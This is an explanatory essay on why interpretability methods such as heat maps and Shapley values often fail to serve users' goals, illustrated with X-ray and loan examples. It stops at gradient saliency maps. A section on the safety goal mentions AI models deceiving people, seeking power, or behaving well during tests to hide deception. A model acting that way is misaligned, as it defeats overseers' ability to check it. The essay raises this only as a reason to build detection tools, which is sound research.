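# The Gap Between the Goals of Interpretable Machine Learning and Its Methods

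## What is the gap between goals and methods?

Interpretable machine learning is a branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of machine learning systems understandable to people. It grew out of a worry that the most capable systems had become too complex for anyone to understand how they worked, and it largely overlaps with explainable AI. Its products include heat maps laid over images, short lists of rules that stand in for a larger system, and studies of the computations inside language models. People want these to help them decide whether to trust a system, find its faults, and check that it treats people fairly and safely. But researchers design and rank most of their methods by scores that a computer can calculate without involving users, so a method can score well without serving its intended purpose.

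### A hospital and a heat map

Suppose a hospital is about to buy a classifier that takes a chest X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia. The radiology department is worried because X-rays show more than anatomy. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the field to mark left or right, and some machines add text to the image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a hospital whose inpatient wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text, which the researchers noticed only by looking through the images by hand.

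Marks like these can correlate with disease. Portable scanners are often used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so a mark that identifies a portable scanner also indicates how ill the patient probably is. A classifier could learn to use the mark instead of the lungs. It would do well on images from the hospital that supplied its training data, but its accuracy would drop when the hospital replaced its scanners.

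The hospital asks the vendor whether the classifier relies on the mark. The vendor sends a heat map, which colours the parts of the X-ray that supposedly mattered most to the output, and adds that the heat-map method ranked first on a published benchmark. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe heat maps as the usual remedy for opaque medical classifiers. The hope is that a doctor who sees the map next to the output will notice if the model relies on the wrong region.

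One of the best-documented benchmarks, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), compares heat maps with outlines that radiologists drew around the signs of disease on each X-ray. It uses two measures. Intersection over union is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate, which is more lenient, is how often the hottest pixel falls inside the outline.

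Both numbers depend on where a doctor sees disease, but the hospital wants to know what the classifier uses. The two match only if the classifier uses the disease. If it uses the metal token instead, a map that correctly highlights the corner of the image loses points for missing the doctor's outline, while a map that wrongly highlights the lungs gains them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review that catalogues 41 metrics for explanations, lists this failure to account for a model's use of background among the known limits of automatic scores. It also notes that trivial strategies, such as always highlighting the centre of the image, can do well on some of these scores.

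The choice of images creates a less obvious problem. Saporta and colleagues reported their main results on X-rays where the disease was present and the classifier had found it, so that the heat maps would not be penalised for the classifier's mistakes. This is a sensible way to compare heat-map methods, but it leaves out false alarms about healthy patients, whose X-rays have no disease to outline. Those false alarms are some of the harm done by a classifier that relies on a scanner mark. A poor score would not have settled much either, since, as Saporta and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies with the model or the heat-map method.

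*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a more direct test. Researchers swapped the left–right markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, then recorded how the classifier's output changed. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size. Interpretability methods, including heat maps, had suggested which features to test, but the swap tested whether the markers affected the output.

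### Narrow objectives and broad uses

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that methods "typically optimize diverse but narrow technical objectives", while the uses that researchers claim for them "remain broad and often underspecified". A technical objective is the precise question about a model that a method addresses, such as how the output changes when one part of the input is missing. The broad uses include "debugging" and "trust". The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton had made a similar complaint earlier, but Chen, Li and colleagues find fault with both the methods and the claimed uses. The methods are too narrow to achieve these uses, which are themselves too vague for anyone to check whether a method has achieved them.

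"Debugging", for example, covers many different jobs. A developer might want to find a spurious correlation, which is a pattern in the training data, such as the scanner mark, that a model relies on even though it is not a sound reason for the prediction. Or the developer might want to find rare inputs on which the model behaves badly. A method that helps with one job may be no help with the other. Chen and colleagues therefore want claims of practical value to refer to a target use case, which is a real problem specified closely enough to test whether a method helps a given user solve it. "Let our imaging staff tell whether this classifier's output depends on the scanner mark" comes close to meeting this standard, while "Understand the X-ray classifier" is not specific enough.

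The field focuses on narrow technical objectives partly because they are tractable. From a technical objective and a few further choices, researchers can define a proxy metric, an automatically computed score that they use to build or rank methods in place of the motivating goal. A computer can maximise this score directly. Researchers can also test how well hospital staff spot a scanner mark, but it is much less obvious how to maximise the staff's success.

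Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that people turn to interpretability when they care about something they cannot fully quantify, such as safety or non-discrimination. If the system can explain its reasoning, a person can judge whether the reasoning is sound. Researchers who then replace interpretability with a number bring back the problem it was meant to address.

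### The working vocabulary

In this literature, a model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, written *x*, and returns an output. For the hospital, *x* is one X-ray and the output is a probability of pneumonia. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a pixel or patch of pixels in an image, a word in a text, or the income field in a loan application.

A post-hoc explanation, such as the vendor's heat map, is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A model is interpretable by design when its own form, such as a short rule list, is meant to be readable without a separate explanation. Some researchers distinguish "explainable" from "interpretable" to mark this difference. Chen and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't affect how one should test an explanation, and that seems right for the hospital's purposes.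 The radiology department would learn no more about the scanner mark from a rule list with conditions like "patch 14 is bright" than from an opaque network.

Faithfulness, which other papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. It is easy to confuse with plausibility. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, defines plausibility as agreement between an explanation and the answer a human expert would give. The benchmark with the radiologists' outlines measures plausibility. In the framework's own example, which is close to the hospital's, a heat map highlights patient information printed in the background of a scan. It would score badly against an outline of the tumour, but it could accurately describe what a flawed classifier does.

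Faithfulness itself leaves something open. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that one can only judge accuracy against a definite claim, and that a highlighted region does not come with one. It could mean that the region is enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on the region. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier gives to pneumonia, and let *R* be the highlighted region. Two common scores are

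- sufficiency: *s*(*x*) − *s*(only *R* kept), where a small drop counts as faithful;
- comprehensiveness: *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* removed), where a large drop counts as faithful.

In an invented example, an X-ray shows both the metal token and a cloudy patch of lung, and either alone is almost enough to produce the classifier's full score. The classifier gives the full image 0.90, the image with only the token left 0.88, and the image with only the token removed 0.86. The explanation "it was the token" therefore does very well on sufficiency (a drop of 0.02) and very badly on comprehensiveness (a drop of only 0.04). Both results are correct, but the hospital should care more about sufficiency here, because a token that is enough by itself could make the classifier flag a patient with clear lungs. That judgement comes from the hospital's situation, not from the word "faithful".

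An explanation's usefulness is how much it improves a user's success at a target use case. This depends on the explanation itself, how it looks on the screen, what the user already knows, what instructions they have, and what they do with the explanation.

### Faithful but useless, helpful but unfaithful

Chen and colleagues consider confusing faithfulness with usefulness a common mistake in evaluation. The X-ray case shows how much the two can differ.

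Suppose a method blacks out one pixel at a time and records the change in the classifier's output. For a 224 by 224 image, a common size for such classifiers, this produces 50,176 numbers, each of which correctly measures the effect of blacking out that pixel. But the metal token covers many pixels. Blacking out any one of them leaves the token legible and barely changes the output, so the numbers over the token are all close to zero even if the classifier relies on nothing else. The explanation meets its technical objective but is useless to the radiology department, and anyone who took the blank corner as reassurance that the classifier ignores the token would be worse off than before.

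Now suppose a method highlights sharp, high-contrast edges whatever the model has learned. A metal token has such edges, so the map highlights the corner where it sits. A technician becomes suspicious, covers the token, and finds that the classifier's output collapses. The map helped only by luck. It would have highlighted the token even if the classifier ignored it, and the staff would then have looked for a fault that did not exist.

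That second story also shows why faithfulness still matters. Shanklin and colleagues note that most uses of explanations require it, especially when someone treats the explanation as evidence of why a model behaved as it did. A clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence needs a faithful explanation, as does a developer trying to remove a spurious feature. For such users, faithfulness is almost necessary for an explanation to help dependably, though the single-pixel map shows that it is far from sufficient.

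Plausibility does not have the same standing, which matters for the order of the tests. Lago and colleagues recommend that a method pass checks of consistency, plausibility and fidelity before experts evaluate its usefulness, to save money and filter out misleading explanations. But for a classifier that relies on the scanner mark, the plausibility check could reject the maps that reveal the problem. Lago and colleagues do say that evaluators should assess plausibility and fidelity independently, and a low score on one with a high score on the other is probably the most informative result the hospital could receive.

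### Three levels of evaluation

The people who take part in a test and the task they are given affect what the test can establish. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels on this basis, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) still uses their labels to separate metrics that involve users from metrics that do not.

**Application-grounded evaluation** tests an explanation by having experts use it on the real task or a shortened version of it. The hospital could take several classifiers, some of which a researcher has deliberately trained to rely on the scanner mark, and ask its imaging staff to pick those out with and without the heat map. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how well an explanation written by another person helps with the same task. Success supports a strong but narrow claim, that this explanation helps these people do this job. Staff who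 find scanner marks with a heat map may still miss some other fault, and the result may not hold for a doctor with two minutes at a bedside. These experiments are also slow and take up the time of expensive specialists.

**Human-grounded evaluation** still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. In a forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In a counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. Participants may also just choose the better of two explanations, which tests little beyond first impressions. Such studies suit general claims about the quality of explanations, for example that people under time pressure follow one format better than another. They can lend some support to a claim about a particular application if the simplified task is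 close to the real one. If lay people correctly predict how a classifier labels holiday photographs, they have shown that they can follow the explanation, but not that radiographers would notice a scanner mark.

**Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no human participants. A computer scores each explanation using a formal definition as a proxy for quality. The vendor's benchmark is of this type because, although radiologists supplied the answer key, nobody in the benchmark used a heat map to do anything. At this level, a researcher can claim only that a method does better than its rivals by a stated definition. Even this can be less impressive than it sounds because, as Chen and colleagues remark, a method should be expected to do well on a proxy for the objective it was built around. Absolute scores are even harder to interpret, since few of the metrics come with any threshold for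 what counts as a good explanation, according to *Unifying VXAI*.

Doshi-Velez and Kim still consider automatic scores appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used, when a method is immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical. Their rule is that a paper's claim should match its evaluation. A paper that claims to help doctors should not rely on a score that involves no doctors, just as a paper that claims to make a system more reliable could not support that claim by reporting only accuracy.

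A proxy can support a claim about users only if there is evidence that the two rise and fall together. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and cells that record how well each method served each task. With enough cells filled, researchers could look for the properties that predict success and use proxies with some confidence. They concede that the table would be expensive, since each cell requires an experiment in a real application. Chen and colleagues propose establishing the connections one at a time, treating each method as a potential "diagnostic" for a specific problem. The hospital needs only the result for its own staff using this heat map to look for a scanner mark, which the vendor's benchmark doesn't provide.

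## What do people want interpretability for, and is it one goal?

The radiology department wanted to know only whether the classifier's output depends on a scanner mark. Researchers usually justify their methods with broader aims, and Lipton (2016) concluded in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that those aims have too little in common to share a name. Researchers called models interpretable without defining the word, and their reasons for wanting interpretability differed and sometimes conflicted.

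### Lipton's five motives

Researchers normally evaluate a model by scoring its predictions against the correct answers. People who also ask for an explanation must want something that the score doesn't measure. Lipton groups these goals into trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making.

Trust has several meanings, discussed in the next part. Causality is a motive because researchers often hope to find causes in models, or at least hypotheses that an experiment could test, but models learn only associations. Transferability is the hope that a model will keep working when conditions change. In Lipton's example, a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. These patients had died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to treat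 first, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

Informativeness matters when a person makes the final decision. A student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper learns little from just the name of a conference, even if the advice is good. Similarly, a diagnostic model could help a doctor more by also retrieving similar past cases. People also want interpretability for fairness. Courts, banks and employers use predictions about people, and high accuracy gives little assurance that those predictions don't discriminate by race.

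Lipton then lists the properties that supposedly make a model interpretable. Some are kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For example, training a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, provably settles on a single solution. The rest are post-hoc explanations: a written justification, a picture of what the model has learned, an account of one prediction such as a heat map, or a set of examples that the model treats as similar.

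The properties said to make a model interpretable are a poor match for the reasons people want interpretability. A decomposable model can mislead someone who is looking for causes. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight is easy to read in both cases, but a reader can't tell from it what the vaccine does.

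Credit scoring has a similar problem with transferability. The American company FICO chose a simple type of model partly because it was interpretable. But borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. If enough borrowers do this, the score stops predicting repayment, no matter how interpretable the model is.

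Written justifications may help someone who wants useful information but not someone who is checking for discrimination. Lipton describes a system in which one model played a game while another learned to produce the explanations that human players had given. The second model's explanations could sound right without describing how the first model chose its moves. Lipton compares this with admissions decisions that people attributed to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was often race or gender.

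Lipton argues from examples like these, which are enough to show that no single property serves all five motives, but not that a particular property fails to serve a particular motive. Lipton therefore asks researchers who propose a post-hoc method to state a clear objective and give evidence that the method achieves it.

### What "trust" could mean

If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test result provides it, and Lipton points out that an explanation would add nothing. But people can accept that a model is accurate and still distrust its use. Someone might believe a forecast of where police will record crimes, yet doubt that it accounts for racial bias in past records or for the effect of sending more officers to the same streets.

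Trust might also mean comfort. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge describes a conference audience being asked who should remove a tumour. They could choose a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death or a robot with a 2% risk whose workings nobody knew. All but one chose the human. Comfort would be valuable here if it persuaded patients to accept the safer operation. But a soothing explanation could persuade them whether or not it was true, and it could just as easily persuade them to accept a robot with a 20% risk.

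A third meaning is knowing when the model is wrong. Lipton observes that it matters which cases a model gets right, as well as how many. Suppose a classifier and a radiologist each answer yes or no for 1,000 X-rays and each make 50 mistakes. If they make the same 50, they never disagree, and the radiologist gains nothing by checking the classifier. If none of their mistakes overlap, they disagree on 100 X-rays, and each is right on 50 of them. The radiologist would still make 50 mistakes by always overruling the classifier or always deferring to it, but would make none by knowing which of them was right each time. The classifier is 95% accurate in both situations, but an explanation could help only in the second, by showing the radiologist which answer to trust on those 100 X-rays.

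Public agencies face this problem when they act on predictions of rare events. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of inspecting homes for lead. If 5% of homes have a hazard and a model is right about 30% of the homes it flags, inspectors who follow it will find hazards six times as often as they would by choosing homes at random, but they will still find none in 70% of the homes they visit. An explanation could help if it showed that some of those predictions rested on irrelevant factors.

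An explanation that helps in this way will sometimes reduce trust. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine an algorithm for allocating donated organs that is simple and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood the algorithm would rightly trust it less. Researchers who scored explanations by how much they increased trust would count an explanation that revealed this rule as a failure.

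### When does anyone need an explanation?

Lipton traces all five motives to a mismatch between the score that researchers optimise and the consequences that matter once people use the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim use a similar idea to judge when an explanation is necessary, arguing that it is needed when people have specified the problem incompletely.

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" distinguishes incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers may be unsure where a missile is, but they can calculate the likely error in their estimate and plan around it. A bank that wants to lend fairly can't do the same for its definition of fairness, because there may be biases that nobody at the bank has thought of. Incompleteness also arises in safety, since nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and in science, where researchers have no complete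 definition of the knowledge they are after. The objective itself can be incomplete too. For example, a clinic might choose the treatments that control cholesterol best without considering whether patients will keep taking them. Even when two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, are each defined precisely, the problem is still incomplete if nobody knows in advance how to trade one against the other.

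Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that an explanation is unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust its decisions. Their examples of systems that don't need explanations include postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, so high stakes alone don't make explanations necessary.

This account identifies a common cause of the demand for interpretability, but not a common goal. The bank and the clinic have both left something out of their specifications, but an explanation that exposes the bank's omission may not resemble one that exposes the clinic's. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe explanations as only one way to reveal such omissions, so another way might be better.

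### Krishnan's case against interpretability

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, pursues that possibility and disputes the widespread view that machine learning has a "black box problem" at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. "Interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms.
2. Without a clear concept, nobody can judge whether some technical feature of a model amounts to interpretability.
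3. In many cases people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination.
4. People can pursue those ends by means that look nothing like an interpretation of the algorithm.
5. Treating interpretability as the problem therefore mistakes one possible solution for the problem itself. Where possible, people should discuss the ends instead.

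Defining "interpretable" as "understandable" still leaves open what people should understand, as Pedeferri (2021) notes in a summary of Krishnan's *Against Interpretability*. It could be the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. An account of the inner workings may not justify the prediction. Krishnan compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons were firing.

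People can often achieve the goals of interpretability by other means. A bank worried about discrimination can compare how often its model rejects creditworthy applicants from different groups, which requires only the model's outputs and repayment records. Babic and colleagues point to paracetamol, which people trust because of institutions and testing, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They argue that the important question about an algorithm that allocates organs is whether the resulting distribution is morally defensible, and that describing the calculation doesn't answer it. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

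These substitutes work best when someone already knows what to test. The bank has to decide which groups to compare, and a clinical trial supports using a classifier only under conditions like those of the trial. So the argument that problems are incompletely specified limits Krishnan's conclusion. People can usually test directly for likely failures if they can list them. Otherwise, an explanation may suggest where to look, as interpretability methods did before the COVID-19 marker swap, though looking through the data, as Zech and colleagues did, is another way to find out.

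Under Krishnan's argument, anyone who proposes an interpretability method must say what purpose it serves and why a more direct route wouldn't achieve that purpose. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

### Can one definition unite the goals?

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reply to the charge that interpretability is an unclear concept. They define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one.

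In their view, neural networks already have explanations. When a network classifies breast tissue from a mammogram, its weights, the pixel values and the rule that it outputs the most probable class together entail the classification, so they explain it. A larger network's explanation is longer and harder for people to understand, but it is still an explanation. To make it easier to follow, an interpreter might restrict it to one patient, or replace a variable called *v* with the words "radiologically white tissue". This may mean leaving things out. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explainable AI for broadly accepting such omissions.

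The definition is clear and fits many methods, which weakens Krishnan's first premise more than the rest of the argument. Erasmus and colleagues find it compelling that the underlying problems have other solutions, and say only that this is no reason to stop defining interpretability. They also hold that understanding depends partly on the person, so an explanation may be clear to the engineer who built a network but obscure to a radiologist. A single definition of interpretation therefore covers many different tasks, depending on who needs to understand what.

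### Different users, different goals

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) defines a system as opaque to a particular person when that person doesn't know the facts they would need to explain its behaviour. In Zednik's example of software that estimates loan risk, a teller who enters an applicant's details needs to know what the fields mean. The developers need to identify and change the variables that affect the system's behaviour. An examiner, such as a regulator, needs to determine whether the system complies with privacy and anti-discrimination law.

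Amarasinghe and colleagues, drawing on their experience of more than a hundred public policy projects, describe how such needs differ among the people concerned with one system. Some American police departments use models to predict which officers are most likely to be involved in unjustified force or other misconduct, so that the department can offer them counselling, training or different duties. The table, based on Amarasinghe and colleagues' account, shows who would want an explanation and why.

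| User | Goal | What an explanation might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find errors in the model or data | The model uses a case status that the department recorded only after the incident |
| Senior police officer | Decide whether to adopt the system | Which factors generally raise an officer's risk score |
| Internal affairs staff | Decide whether to act on a particular warning | Why this officer has a high score, and whether the reasons are sensible |
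| Internal affairs staff | Choose what kind of help to offer | The score reflects a run of high-stress call-outs |
| Officer with a high score | Dispute the score or lower it | Mistakes in the records, and changes the officer could make |

An explanation that suits one row may be useless in another. A developer might be able to work with "positive first principal component of arrest data", a statistical summary of many columns, but a senior officer needs something like "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years". The internal affairs staff appear twice because they make two decisions: whether a warning is credible, which requires knowing what the model relied on, and which remedy to choose, which requires knowing what would reduce the officer's risk. The second is a question about causes. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of the model aren't truly causal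 and suggest having experts help connect them to possible remedies.

Their scheme groups regulators with policymakers and places both under "trust and adoption". That seems a poor fit for auditors. A department considering a purchase may be looking for reasons to go ahead, but an auditor should be looking for violations, and an explanation that increases confidence could get in the way.

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) argues that one user can need several explanations, so naming the user isn't enough. For example, a loan applicant interested in machine learning might ask both why the bank rejected the application and how the system works internally, and would need a separate explanation for each. Buchholz therefore asks researchers to specify the topic, recipient, and goal of an explanation, and the instrument that produces it. They should start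 with the goal, then choose an instrument that serves it.

Buchholz applies this to counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to an input that would change the model's output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The explanation may help the applicant dispute the decision if the recorded income is wrong. But it is a less reliable guide to getting a loan later, because it ignores the other effects of the applicant's actions. An applicant who moved to a distant city for a better salary might also face higher rent and lose a long record with one employer. Buchholz concludes that nobody should use counterfactual explanations for the second goal, even though both goals involve the same topic and the same person.

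This approach accepts much of what Krishnan says about ends. Buchholz still treats producing an explanation as the core of the field. That is reasonable for someone choosing between explanations, but it doesn't show that the person needs one. Boge takes this point further by separating proximate aims from ultimate ones. The proximate aim may always be to explain some aspect of a model to someone. The ultimate aim depends on the setting and may have nothing to do with explanation. In medicine it could be saving lives, and in a dispute over automated hiring it could be establishing who is responsible. Boge argues that in science the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomenon under study, so a biologist who has learned how a model predicts protein shapes may still have learned little about proteins.

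In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar view of medicine, treating opacity as a problem to the extent that it threatens two purposes: making models work beyond the data they were built on, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Both purposes are specific enough to test. Some goals also involve values that no explanation of the model can settle. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) criticises Zednik's framework for concentrating on what people need to know and leaving out social and moral values. An applicant may learn exactly how a bank used their home address and still have good reason to object to its use.

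### What the law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Before it took effect, Lipton wrote that nobody had settled what form an explanation should take, or how to prove that it was correct rather than merely appeasing. Lipton argued that if people are to contest decisions, explanations should make claims that they could show to be false, and there should be a way to correct the decision when they do. Buchholz later complained that neither the GDPR nor the draft AI Act specified exactly what its transparency requirements were for.

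The EU's Court of Justice clarified the GDPR requirement in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent changes in their personal data would have led to a different result.

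The ruling specifies who the explanation is for, what it is about and much of its purpose, since it should help the customer exercise the right to challenge the decision. The ruling also rejects explanations that Erasmus and colleagues would call complete but hard to understand. The court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, but many changes might have produced a better result, and the ruling doesn't settle which a company should report.

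Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. If a bank employee made the decision after seeing a risk score, a good explanation would cover what the employee did with the score. A heat map or a list of the model's most important inputs would leave that out.

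### The safety goal

Researchers who worry about dangerous AI have a different goal, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He hoped for the equivalent of a brain scan for AI models, one with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive people or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users get around a model's restrictions. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei bet that it would take five to ten years to become a sophisticated way to diagnose even very advanced systems.

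Amodei's case for looking inside a model, rather than only testing its behaviour, also answers Krishnan. A model that deceives people might behave well during a test, and Amodei compares testing it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The bank in the earlier example doesn't have this problem, because its rejection rates don't depend on the model's honesty. The risk of deception is a good reason to want evidence beyond behaviour, but it doesn't show that interpretability methods will supply it.

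The target has a date and an obvious user, the developer who must decide whether a model is safe to release, but it is less clear what would count as success. To check whether a method detects "most" problems, someone needs a list of problems to count, and to check whether it does so "reliably", they need limits on both missed problems and false alarms. Amodei's essay gives other reasons for interpretability too. Lenders must by law be able to explain mortgage decisions, and scientists can't yet learn much from models' biological predictions. A tool that caught every deceptive model might help neither the lender nor the biologist. Amodei acknowledged that there was still a gap "from abstract theory to practical value". Even if researchers could identify every concept and mechanism inside a model, he wrote, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce the risks.

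## What do the methods compute?

Lenders, doctors and safety researchers may all want to understand a model, but each of the methods available to them carries out one particular calculation. Chen and colleagues sort post-hoc methods into four families:

- Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output.
- Local approximation fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input.
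- Counterfactual explanations, like the bank's advice about a £45,000 income, look for a change that would alter the output.
- Training-example importance estimates how much each example in the training data affected an output.

Each family also has versions that describe a model as a whole. Models that are interpretable by design can be used to answer the same kinds of question, and Chen and colleagues ask their designers to specify which one. Researchers also use other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to study the internals of language models.

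### Shapley values

Most attribution methods compare the input with a reference input, such as an all-black image or an average loan applicant, and divide the difference between the model's two outputs among the features. When features interact, there is no obvious way to divide it, because the effect of one feature depends on which others are already present.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem, how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. To apply the solution to a model, start with the reference input and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each switch. Then repeat this for every possible order of features. The average change for feature *i* is its Shapley value:

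φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*M* is the number of features. The sum covers every set *S* of features that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have their actual values and the others have their reference values, so the second bracket is the effect of switching *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, where ! means factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1).

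Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a widely used method called SHAP. They proved that, among attributions that add up a number for each feature, only Shapley values have all of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the values add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
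- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its value does not fall.

The proof determines how to divide the difference for a given *v*, but there are several ways to choose *v*. SHAP defines *v*(*S*) as the model's average output over inputs that match the one being explained on the features in *S*. This average is hard to calculate, so people often treat the features as independent or replace each feature outside *S* with its average value. The number of sets also doubles with every extra feature, passing a million at 20, so SHAP usually estimates its values from a sample of sets.

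### Two loan models with the same explanation

Suppose a loan applicant has a low income and high debt, and the reference applicant has neither. Model A refuses anyone with at least one of the two, and model B refuses only people with both. In the table, 1 means refusal and 0 means approval.

| Flaws present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference applicant) | 0 | 0 |
| Low income only | 1 | 0 |
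| High debt only | 1 | 0 |
| Both (the actual applicant) | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders, so each has a weight of ½. Under model A, adding low income to the reference applicant changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding it after high debt changes nothing, because the model already refuses. Under model B, low income changes nothing by itself but changes the output from 0 to 1 when high debt is already present. The Shapley values for low income are therefore:

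- Model A: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½
- Model B: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

The calculation for high debt is the same, so each flaw gets ½ under both models. But under model A the applicant must fix both flaws to get the loan, while under model B fixing either one is enough. The attributions are correct, since they have all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties and add up to the full difference of 1. Still, the applicant can't learn from them which flaws to fix, because averaging over the orders discards the information about which combinations of changes would work.

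*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives a version of this example with a third, irrelevant feature, and finds the same effect in data from the lending company Lending Club. The researchers simulated a lender that refused any applicant whose estimated chance of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, they treated the loan amount and annual income as the only features that could change. SHAP gave each feature a value of 0.5, and changing either one to its average would have led to approval. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the SHAP values stayed at 0.5 each.

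A feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still be decisive. In another example from the same paper, a model approves or refuses based on three features, and changing any one of them would reverse its decision. The third feature gets a value of zero because its positive effects when features are added in some orders cancel its negative effects in others. Later impossibility theorems showed that such problems extend beyond small invented models.

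### What the user must choose

Someone who computes Shapley values must first decide which output to explain. Lenders' models usually produce a score, and the lender applies a threshold to it to make a decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* describes a case where the score is 22, the threshold is 1, and the features' Shapley values for the score are 6, 6 and 10. The feature with the largest value has no effect on the decision, because it raises the score only when one of the other features has already raised the score to the threshold.

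The reference input matters as much. If the reference applicant for model B already had high debt, low income would get a Shapley value of 1 and high debt would get 0. Both sets of values are correct, but one explains why the model refused this applicant rather than someone with neither problem, and the other rather than someone with the same debt and a better income.

Real data may allow several reasonable references. One Lending Club applicant asked for $16,122 more than the average loan, but only $123 more than a formula predicted from the applicant's other details. The applicant's income was $9,065 below the average and $32,568 below the formula's prediction. An analyst who uses averages could therefore blame the size of the loan, while one who compares similar applicants would hardly notice it.

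The usual proxy metrics for attribution, such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, measure how much the output changes when features are removed or altered in order of their supposed importance. Suppose the explanation consists of low income alone. Removing it leaves model A's output unchanged, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness score, but reduces model B's output from 1 to 0, which is the best possible. The scores reflect a difference between the models that the Shapley values don't show, although the attribution was equally correct for both.

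### Heat maps from gradients

For images, many methods avoid switching features on and off by using gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if one number in the calculation changed very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a heat map, now often called a saliency map, that colours each pixel by the size of its gradient:

saliency(*i*) = | ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*(*i*) |

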